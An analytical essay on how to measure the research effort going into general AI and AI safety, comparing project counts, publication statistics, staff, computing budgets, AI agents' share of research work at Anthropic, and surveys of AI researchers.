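Fitzgerald and colleagues did not count Google Brain because they judged that it focused on narrow AI, although it was one of Google's main AI research groups and its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI. They also looked carefully for AGI projects at seven other large companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none, which they thought was notable given how much money those companies had. They added that Apple was known for secrecy, so it might have had a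 project hidden from outsiders.

The argument for reassurance assumes that only research labelled "general" counts. Fitzgerald and colleagues' list can't be evidence for this, because they applied that assumption to deep learning when they compiled it. So anyone who cites the 72 projects to show that little research was bringing general AI closer is assuming what they need to prove.

There is also evidence against the premise. OpenAI, one of the four largest projects on the 2020 list, built GPT-3, its best-known system at the time, using the transformer, which Google published in 2017. Some of the transformer's inventors worked at Google Brain, which the list left out. This is only one case of spillover, but an important one, since today's language models are based on transformers.

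A little spillover from a large field can add up to a lot of work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people outside the 72 projects worked on deep learning and that 5% of their work also brought general AI closer. That would equal another 1,000 people working on general AI full time, nearly doubling the estimate of 1,100. If the share were 1%, it would add only 200. Nobody had measured the share, and it could not be worked out from a list of projects.

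Counting everyone in deep learning would overstate the effort, since an engineer who trains a neural network to spot faulty welds is unlikely to be bringing general AI any closer. Leaving deep learning out of the survey would have mattered little if the field had turned out to be a dead end, but the progress of language models since 2020 makes the omission look much more serious.

Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if general AI could come from deep learning, the field "would look substantially different from the picture painted in this paper". They recommended more research on how likely that was. Their count is useful for finding organisations that had declared an interest in general AI, and for seeing who ran them and where, but it does not measure all the research that might lead to general AI.

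### Stated goals as a test

Counting projects by their stated goals makes some sense, because anyone can check a public statement, and a company that declares a goal may hire people and spend money to reach it. But companies choose their words for many reasons. In 2020, 45 of the 72 projects were in for-profit companies, yet only three of the 72 named profit as a goal, and more than half said they wanted to benefit humanity. Presumably more than three wanted to make money, so their statements about general AI deserve caution too.

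Many more large companies now say they are pursuing general AI than in 2020, when OpenAI and DeepMind already did. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain, which Fitzgerald and colleagues had left off their 2020 list, with DeepMind, one of the four largest projects on it. Facebook, which had one medium-sized project on the list, became Meta, and in January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its long-term aim was to build general intelligence. Amazon and Alibaba were among the seven companies where Fitzgerald and colleagues had found no project. Amazon announced a laboratory with AGI in its name in December 2024, and Alibaba's chief executive described AGI as the company's primary goal in February 2025. Microsoft, which was already on the list, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025.

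These announcements came with real investment, but part of the change was in how companies described their work. When Google merged its two groups, the number of people in an organisation that aimed at general AI jumped, though many of them presumably went on with the same work. This suggests that the 2020 count was so low partly because large companies weren't yet using the term.

Work on general AI has also become harder to separate from a company's other work. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues could try to judge how much of Microsoft Research AI was working on general AI. If a company now uses one language model to answer customers, write software and assist scientists, the same engineers may be improving it for all three.

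## Counting publications on general AI and on safety

A list of projects depends on what organisations say they are trying to build, whereas research papers describe the work itself. Databases of papers also include deep learning alongside other fields. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can cover millions of papers at once, but someone still has to decide which ones are about general AI or safety, and different methods can give very different results.

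### How a count works

Researchers start by choosing a database. An English-only database leaves out much of China's research, and one limited to the leading conferences leaves out most AI papers from hospitals and engineering departments.

Researchers then define the topic, most simply by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They can also use citations. Papers on the same subject tend to cite each other, so a computer can sort them into clusters, and a person can decide which clusters are relevant. A third method is to label some papers by hand and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns to label the rest. Whichever method researchers use, they should check a sample of the results by hand. Finally, they divide the number of papers on the topic by the number of AI papers in the database.

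That last step also needs a definition of AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a Stanford workshop where experts discussed how competing definitions make it hard to tell growth in AI research from growth in neighbouring subjects.

Every method makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an irrelevant paper that the method picks out, and a false negative is a relevant paper that it misses. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) were wary of using "bias" as a keyword for research on AI's harms, because AI researchers also use it as a technical term unrelated to prejudice. Keywords can also miss relevant papers. *New features*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, calls keyword searches "brittle", because researchers may forget an important term or the field may start using different words.

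In an invented example, a database holds 10,000 AI papers, and an expert who read them all would judge 400 (4%) to be about safety. One team searches for "safety" and "alignment". The search picks up papers on road safety and on aligning sentences in two languages, and misses papers that use neither word, such as some on explaining a neural network's decisions. Another team trains a cautious classifier on the same papers.

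| | Keyword search | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Papers picked out | 600 | 250 |
| Of these, really about safety | 200 | 225 |
| False positives | 400 | 25 |
| False negatives | 200 | 175 |
| Reported share | 6% | 2.5% |

The first team's reported share is more than twice the second team's, and neither is close to the true 4%. Both teams could correct their results if they knew their error rates. A third of the 600 papers that the keyword search picked out were about safety, and these were half of all the safety papers, so the true number is 600 × ⅓ ÷ ½ = 400. The same calculation for the classifier (250 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5625) also gives 400.

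It is much easier to estimate false positives than false negatives. A team can read 100 of the papers its classifier selected and count how many are not about safety. But the classifier rejected 9,750 papers, and fewer than 2% of them are about safety. If the team reads 100 of the rejected papers at random, there is about a one in six chance that it will find no safety papers and conclude that the classifier missed none. If it finds four, it will estimate that the classifier missed 390.

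### Chinese research on general AI

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan that named general AI as a key to leading the world in AI. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs ETO, published a study that used papers from 2018 to 2022 to test whether Chinese scientists were working on general AI.

They first listed abilities that people have but AI systems lacked, then sorted them into 12 categories. These included memory, learning from a few examples, common-sense reasoning, awareness, artificial emotion, and learning by moving around in a body. One category covered computer chips modelled on neurons. Another covered generative AI, including language models, though these were not a focus of the study. The analysts treated work in any category as a precursor to general AI.

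The analysts then searched several databases in Chinese and English and found about 500 documents. They removed pure neuroscience and set aside many papers on connecting brains to computers. They scored the rest on an expert's opinion, the journal's standing, the funder, citations and downloads. About a third scored well, and the analysts found another 130 papers by searching for other work by the same authors. Further searches, based on leading scientists, funding codes and conference proceedings, brought the final collection to 850. The analysts left out thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and facial recognition, mostly because the technology was routine.

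The 850 papers covered all 12 categories, and another 61 discussed general AI without working on any particular part of it. More than 2,000 people at 370 Chinese institutions wrote the papers. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward general AI "are genuine and must be taken seriously". It also found that most of the research came from Beijing, and that foreign co-authors contributed to it but did not drive it.

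The figure for Beijing is probably too high. CSET credits five institutions there with 587 papers, or 70% of the collection, but 587 is the sum of the five institutions' totals, so a paper with authors at both Peking University and Tsinghua University would count twice. Such papers are probably common, because the institutions work closely together and many authors have more than one affiliation.

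Fitzgerald and colleagues found only five Chinese projects in 2020, but they left out deep learning groups that had not declared general AI as their goal. CSET's count of 370 institutions is not evidence that they overlooked the rest, because CSET chose papers by subject and included machine learning research on humanlike abilities even if the scientists involved had never mentioned general AI. CSET described this as work that leads to general AI "by design or default".

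CSET's approach includes research that isn't labelled "general", but it assumes that work in these 12 categories leads to general AI. An engineer who designs a neuron-like chip may only want a camera that uses less electricity. CSET acknowledged that modelling human thought might not be the quickest or most likely route to general AI, and that the debate between supporters of this approach and supporters of language models was far from resolved. Language models have advanced so much since then that the study, which gave them little attention, now looks less relevant to how close China is to general AI.

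The study also cannot show how much of Chinese AI research is about general AI, because the analysts picked the papers by hand and did not intend them to represent the whole field. They did not apply the same method to another country. A similar search in the United States would presumably find hundreds of papers too, since American researchers also study memory and reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that the papers reflect real intentions. An earlier CSET study named 20 Chinese organisations that publicly said they were pursuing general AI. Of these, 17 had papers in the new study's collection, averaging 25 each, compared with about four for all the Chinese institutions. Part of the difference may be because these organisations are large and publish more on every subject.

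### Papers on language models

If language models are a route to general AI, the amount of relevant research is large. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) reports more than 130,000 articles in English on large language models between 2019 and 2024. According to ETO, China's 459,932 AI articles in those years were 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. Language models therefore accounted for about 7% of AI articles, compared with roughly 10% for medical uses of AI, which get much less attention in debates about general AI.

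The share is far higher at leading conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, two other major machine learning conferences and the main conferences on language processing. They found that the share of papers related to generative AI, which includes language models and image generators, rose from about 15% in 2022 to about 50% in 2025.

Most of the gap between 7% and 50% probably comes from what the two counts cover. ETO's 7% is an average over six years, and articles on language models grew almost tenfold in that time. If they grew at a steady rate, about 51,000 of the 130,000 appeared in 2024. That would be 11% to 17% of that year's AI papers, assuming 2024 produced between a sixth and a quarter of the six-year total. The true share may be higher, since much of the growth followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But it would still be well below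 half, because ETO also counts papers from fields that mainly use AI as a tool.

Large technology companies are closer to the conferences in this respect. By ETO's count, Microsoft published 1,418 articles on language models in the six years, about 31% of its AI articles. The shares for Alibaba, Tencent and Meta are between 29% and 30%.

The argument that a small effort is reassuring assumes that the effort will stay small, so the speed of change matters more than the exact share. Papers on generative AI at the conferences rose tenfold, from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025. Much of the early growth in language model research came from people who changed subject. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) analysed 16,979 papers on language models and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science outside language processing. When experienced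 researchers can move in from neighbouring fields, a field can grow without waiting for universities to train new ones.

But many of these papers do nothing to make AI more general. A study of whether chatbots mark essays fairly counts as a paper on language models, just as a new method for teaching models to reason does. Movva and colleagues found that the number of papers on language models in the computers and society category had grown 20-fold, and these are more likely to be about the technology's effects than about how to improve it. The conference figure of 50% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of papers that advance general AI through generative models. Searching for "general intelligence" instead would miss most of the relevant work, because someone who finds a cheaper way to train a language model need not mention general AI.

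### Papers on safety

According to the best-known figure, safety research makes up about 2% of AI research. The figure comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), which estimated that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022.

No standard definition of safety research existed, so ETO wrote one. It covers research on making AI systems work as intended in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes keeping a self-driving car from misreading a scratched road sign and keeping a highly capable machine from pursuing the wrong goal. It also includes explaining AI decisions, monitoring and testing systems, and removing unwanted bias, for example from a credit-scoring program. The definition excludes ethical theory, most privacy research, and research agendas. Public policy papers, such as a proposal for a treaty on superintelligence,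 are less likely to qualify.

CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO's data scientists looked for simple rules, such as keywords, that predicted those labels, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. They used the rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on it, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in their database. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that its figures are estimates. Even a low error rate could matter in a database this large, because wrongly picking out 1% of 1.8 million articles would add 18,000 false positives, more than half of ETO's first estimate of the total number of safety articles.

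Bengio, Hinton and colleagues used a similar figure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024) to argue that safety research was lagging. They put safety at 1–3% of AI publications and called on technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They took the range from ETO and an earlier CSET study, so it is not independent support for the 2%.

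The table puts the older estimates beside newer ones.

| Count | Papers covered | Years | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first estimate | All AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| ETO, second estimate | All AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| ETO, calculated from its latest data | All AI articles in English | 2019–2024 | About 3% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences | 2022 | About 9% |
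| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences | 2025 | About 12% |

The 3% is calculated from two of ETO's tables. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles by authors at American organisations, 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles, out of 1.84 million articles on AI.

The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and a share of "about 2%" could be as high as 2.5%. ETO also improved its database before publishing the latest figures, so part of the change may come from better data.

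Even so, safety's share seems to be rising. The number of safety articles per year roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, growing by 315%. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same period. If AI research exactly doubled and both grew steadily, safety's share would have risen from about 1.3% in 2017 to about 2.6% in 2022, with an average of 2%. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles also grew faster than AI articles within the United States (66% against 35%) and China (365% against 119%).

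Over those six years, about 4.5% of American AI articles were on safety, but only 1.5% of Chinese ones were. The Chinese figure is less reliable because ETO has little access to publications in Chinese and counts only articles with an English title or abstract.

The conference figure of 12% is compatible with ETO's 3%. It covers a single recent year and leaves out the many papers in which engineers or doctors apply AI to their own problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard also used a different definition of safety. The most common topics in their count were false or misleading information, including facts made up by language models, and discrimination and hate speech. A company that wants to sell a reliable chatbot has a commercial reason to work on made-up facts, whether or not it worries about general AI.

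Both counts include research on problems other than controlling general AI, so they can't settle how neglected that problem is. The 12% probably greatly overstates the share of research on control, since most of the papers are about other harms. ETO's figure has the same weakness. The prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety research that ETO found covered themes such as gender bias, algorithmic fairness and attackers who tamper with training data.

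The number of safety papers can also rise while safety research falls behind the research it is meant to keep up with. At the conferences, safety papers more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, from about 600 to over 2,000, and their share of all papers rose by a third. But the number of generative AI papers grew tenfold, so for every ten of them there were about seven safety papers in 2022 and just over two in 2025.

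### What published papers leave out

Companies can do research without publishing it, and those closest to general AI may have the most to keep secret. ETO covers only public research. OpenAI and Anthropic are both missing from its list of the ten companies with the most language model articles between 2019 and 2024, on which ByteDance came tenth with 347. They are also missing from its top ten for safety, which includes the German engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, and Baidu, in tenth place with 76.

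Some evidence suggests that companies' role in published research has shrunk. Movva and colleagues were surprised to find that companies produced a smaller share of language model papers in 2023 than in the previous five years. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning, but that language processing relied increasingly on large collaborations led by companies. The evidence for a general decline is therefore mixed, and the figures from Movva and colleagues are three years old.

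If companies are becoming more secretive, the number of papers could fall even as the effort grows and general AI gets closer. CSET warned that when governments hide strategic research, as they typically do, rivals can make false assumptions, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet Union's missiles during the Cold War.

Secrecy could also distort safety's share. About 7% of the AI articles that Microsoft and Meta published between 2019 and 2024 were on safety, more than twice the worldwide share. These companies may care more about safety than the average university does, or they may publish more of their safety work than of their work on capabilities, because it gives less away to competitors. If they do publish more of it, safety's share of their papers overstates its share of their research.

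A count also gives every paper the same weight. By ETO's figures, the State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's electricity network, published 1,834 AI articles in the six years, more than Meta's 1,746. Other researchers cited Meta's articles an average of 112 times each and State Grid's about ten times. Citations are a rough measure of influence, but counting them instead of articles raises safety research's share of AI research from about 2% to 3.5% in ETO's data up to 2023. The average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16.

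The transformer is an extreme case. Google's researchers first tested it mainly on translation, and they didn't present their paper as work on general AI. A keyword search for general AI would have missed the paper, and a perfect classifier that judged papers by their stated aims would have correctly excluded it. A count of all deep learning research would have included it, but only as one paper among thousands.

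## Counting people, money and computing power

When companies publish little of their research, their staff, spending and chips are better evidence of how much work they do, but these figures are also incomplete. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* points out that the leading developers were private companies, parts of larger companies, or based in places without strong reporting rules. Most numbers therefore came from leaks, executives' remarks and outside estimates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, became an exception in autumn 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its accounts.

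### Staff

Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees and had 300 late that year, according to The Information. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes from the share filing. OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 during 2023. By September 2025 both companies had thousands of full-time staff but were still well behind Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the resources going into AI.)

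Anthropic alone therefore has nearly five times as many people as the rough estimate of 1,100 for all 72 general AI projects in 2020. Many of Anthropic's staff are not researchers. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Vacancies are only a hint about existing staff, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. If only a fifth of Anthropic's staff did research, that would still be 1,060 people, about as many as the estimate for all the 2020 projects combined.

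Comparing one company with another is harder. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of staff, revenue and spending, counts only DeepMind's staff for Google. This leaves out some Google employees who work on AI, and may also leave out support staff, many of whom are included in OpenAI's total. Any figure for Meta's superintelligence group would have the same problem. There is even less information on Chinese developers, and Epoch leaves out Alibaba for lack of data. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but this is weak evidence of their scale because a large technology company can pay for AI research out of its other businesses.

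Staff also account for less of the effort than computing does, at least at Anthropic. The company spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, and nearly $19 billion on computing, about four times as much.

### What the computing budget pays for

AI developers use computing power for research experiments, for training new models, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Only experiments and training count as research effort. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on them in 2024. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, so experiments and training took roughly three quarters of the total. In 2025 they took only about half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip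 Users explorer* (2026), as OpenAI served around a billion users. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, so experiments and training would have taken about $8 billion.

OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its 2024 research money, or 10%, on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and other experiments. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. A small group could therefore catch up with a large one, so a small budget is weak evidence that a project is far behind.

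Anthropic's research share moved in the opposite direction. The table uses figures from the company's IPO filing and estimates that the news site Tom's Hardware made from the filing in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
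| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, share of total | 52% | 66% |

"Internal use" covers anything Anthropic's staff do with Claude, including sales work, so the last two rows somewhat overstate research. Still, the company says its customers wanted more computing power than it had, so it was presumably giving up sales to keep so much for itself. Its total bill has kept rising, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

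Money is an imperfect measure of computing power because chips keep improving. The electricity capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch estimates that its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. Epoch's estimate rises from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
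|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see what share of their chips the parent companies give to these laboratories.

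The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that between 12 and 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the world's AI computing power. Josh You thought the share was probably under half.

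### Why capital spending overstates research

The largest figure people cite for AI is what technology companies spend on buildings and equipment. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' planned AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. After the first-quarter reports, the Financial Times put the combined planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

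Only part of this money supports research on general-purpose AI. Some of it pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, as Axios notes. The owners rent many of the chips to other businesses. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud division. The laboratories also use much of their own share to serve customers.

Suppose the five leading developers use 40% of the new computing power, the same share as before, and put half of that into research and training. Very roughly, a fifth of the $725 billion, or about $145 billion, would then go to that work. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but it is a more sensible starting point than the full amount.

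The $725 billion is an upper limit only for those four companies. It leaves out SpaceXAI, Chinese developers, smaller cloud companies and nearly all salaries. Adding Anthropic's computing bill would count some spending twice, because Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the rent helps pay for data centres already included in those companies' capital spending.

### Narrow systems on the same chips

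A good comparison would be between spending on general-purpose AI and spending on narrow systems. The best evidence is about recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see. At the end of 2025, Meta owned chips equal to about 2.3 million H100s. Outsiders estimated in the middle of that year that Meta divided its chips about equally between its leading AI models and its recommender systems. If that split still held in December, the recommender systems on Facebook and Instagram used the equivalent of about 1.15 million H100s, nearly as much as Anthropic used for everything. The real figure may be lower, because Meta shifted hard toward general-purpose AI late in the year.

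Work on driving and protein structure is harder to separate from work on general AI. Alphabet owns Waymo, a driverless-car company, and DeepMind, which built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate budget for either kind of work. Counting all of DeepMind's staff as working on general AI therefore includes some who work on biology, and Alphabet's capital spending may include computers used to train driving software.

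The technology overlaps as well. Meta's recommender systems are now large transformers, as language models are, and Waymo has built an experimental driving system on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. An engineer who makes transformers cheaper to train may help all of these. In 2015 the Motherboard writer could reasonably say that each narrow system relied on its own shortcuts. When narrow and general systems share a design and run on the same chips, their electricity costs can be counted separately, but the ideas behind them can't.

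### Thirty thousand agents

AI agents now do some of the work too. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public reports on how much of its research is done by AI. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time that August.

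Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, designed by Epoch, that Anthropic used to rate AI's role in its research and development. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's own rating, based on internal messages and documents, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

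Counting agents as staff gives an absurd answer. Thirty thousand agents running day and night work about 5 million hours a week, the same as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and nobody thinks its research is moving as fast as it would with 24 times as many.

One reason is that the amount of work each agent does varies. A person can give a job to one agent or split it among 20, so the count can rise without any more work getting done. People also still choose the goals and check the results, so agents mostly increase what each person can do. Researchers can still work without agents, though slowly. By Anthropic's own account, agents would not finish any part of the measured work without a researcher.

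Research also needs things that agents can't supply, such as chips. If an experiment needs scarce chips for a week, a hundred agents might design it in an hour instead of a day, but the researcher still waits a week for the result. The agents run on chips too, so adding agents to a measure of effort that already includes computing power would count those chips twice.

How much faster the research goes is in dispute. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if its staff gained about ten times as much productivity as it had observed. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called this very doubtful in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the gain meant that people worked faster, the estimate implied that even a 40-fold speed-up would only double progress. The researcher guessed that a fivefold speed-up would be enough,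 and understood a separate forecasting model to imply about eightfold. The same gain in productivity could improve progress modestly or transform the field, depending on who is right.

Other measures of agents' work are also easy to misread. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, passed its monthly spending on staff in April 2026. That comparison leaves out pay in shares, which made up nearly two thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter. Customer prices are also far above the cost of the computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of every dollar after the cost of serving customers, so a dollar of internal use might cost it about 15 cents to run. But a company short of chips could have sold that computing power, so the full price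 is a fair measure of what it gave up.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers each contribute more than 45 times as much code a day as they did in 2024, and that Claude writes over 90% of it. But agents can write a long program where a person would have written a short one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes the engineering that goes into a leading model from the research, and the amount of code measures only the engineering, at best.

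Outside checks have not settled the matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the speed-up with unusual access to Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

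Headcount is therefore becoming a worse guide each year. If a company doubles its research output without hiring anyone, a staff count won't show it. Something like this may already be happening at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about once a month.

### The change since the late 2010s

The effort is no longer small. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Each week, that is nearly as much as Microsoft's $1 billion investment in the company. No AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year when Levin and Maas wrote in 2020. Anthropic, which didn't exist then, spent at least $5.9 billion in six months on computing for research, training and internal use.

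Apollo's peak budget, scaled to the 2020 economy, was about $80 billion a year. If Anthropic's fourth quarter of 2026 costs as much as its third, the company will have spent about $29 billion on computing this year. Together with OpenAI's $50 billion, that nearly equals Apollo's figure. The American economy has grown since 2020, so the two companies' spending is about 0.24% of it, compared with 0.4% for Apollo. Counting only half of OpenAI's spending and two thirds of Anthropic's as research lowers the share to about 0.13%. That is about a third of Apollo's share, and it excludes the companies' spending on salaries.

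Levin and Maas argued that low spending in 2020 was a sign that nobody had a convincing case for AGI being close. Today's spending is weaker evidence that somebody now has one, because language models have become a good business. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and a company with sales like that would pay for better models even if it thought general AI was impossible. Its plans do go beyond the next product, though. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as a plan to have each Claude help build its successor, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

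The growth may slow. In You's scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple what they use every year, while the world's supply triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as chip factories and power stations allow. For the companies to keep quadrupling their use, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from something like $1 trillion. You doubts that this is possible unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. But even if growth stopped, the effort would still be large by the standards of 2015.

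### If language models are not the route

These figures don't refute a narrower version of the argument for reassurance. If language models can never become general AI, most of the money is funding an approach that won't produce it, and the relevant effort is the work on alternatives.

That effort looks tiny by comparison. Excluding the four largest projects, the 2020 list had 68 projects with about 680 people in total, an eighth of Anthropic's present staff. These projects included most of the small groups that came out of the AGI conferences. Some, such as the group at Microsoft, have since moved toward language models, so the number still working on something else may well be lower.

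The Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023, was the best-funded brain-inspired work of that period. Its budget averaged $100 million a year, which would pay for about a day of Anthropic's computing at the company's third-quarter rate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to start a company that teaches AI to predict how the physical world behaves. His company reportedly raised about $1 billion in early 2026, which is very large for a new company but would cover only about nine days of Anthropic's computing bill.

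China may be doing more of this kind of work. The papers on humanlike abilities that CSET collected had more than 2,000 authors, but most of them presumably had other projects too, so the equivalent number of full-time researchers would be much smaller. The large laboratories must also be doing some work on alternatives, but they don't publish budgets for it. If OpenAI had spent 1% of its 2025 research computing budget on ideas unrelated to language models, that would have been about $80 million, a little less than the Human Brain Project's yearly average.

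The small effort on alternatives is reassuring only if it would stay small after one of them started to work. Many of today's resources could move quickly. The same chips can train many kinds of neural network, and Meta's shift in late 2025 shows how fast a rich company can change its priorities. Within months, a large company might devote its chips to a promising idea from a ten-person laboratory, and agents that already write most of Anthropic's code could help develop it.

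For now, though, the boom may be making work harder for those ten people. You reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and universities struggle to compete with a laboratory that pays its staff partly in fast-rising shares. Money also can't directly buy a missing idea, just as it couldn't have bought an atomic bomb in 1935.

How quickly resources could move also depends on which alternative they move to. LeCun's approach uses neural networks, so a language model company could pursue it with much of its current staff and equipment. Wang's NARS, a reasoning system built on its own logic, has no obvious use for large numbers of graphics chips, and engineers experienced in training neural networks would have to learn a different subject before they could help much.

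## What surveys of researchers show

Staff numbers and budgets measure what AI companies do, but an engineer can work on language models and still doubt that they will ever become general AI. Surveys measure the opinions of hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom never give interviews, about where AI is going and what the field should work on. They can't show how much work anyone is doing on general AI, but they may help in judging how much remains to be done.

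### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. A fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

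O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) quote two results from the AAAI survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" (training the same kinds of model with more data and computing power) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. When asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to "the direct pursuit of AGI", which the other 23% favored.

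Some press reports made these results sound stronger than they were. Gizmodo wrote that a panel of hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. The panel had 24 members, and someone can doubt that scaling will be enough but still think it is necessary. TechSpot attributed the 76% to all 475 respondents, but far fewer may have answered that question, because AAAI let people choose their topics. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If 31% also chose AGI, the figure comes from about 147 people. Sampling error would then be about seven percentage points either way, which still leaves a clear majority. The larger uncertainty is whether people who answered the AGI questions think like those who skipped them.

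Answers on other topics may explain why so many were doubtful. Of those who answered questions about reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and logic, as expert systems did. Three quarters of those who answered questions about robots agreed that having a body was important for the future of AI research. People with these views would naturally doubt that a larger language model is enough.

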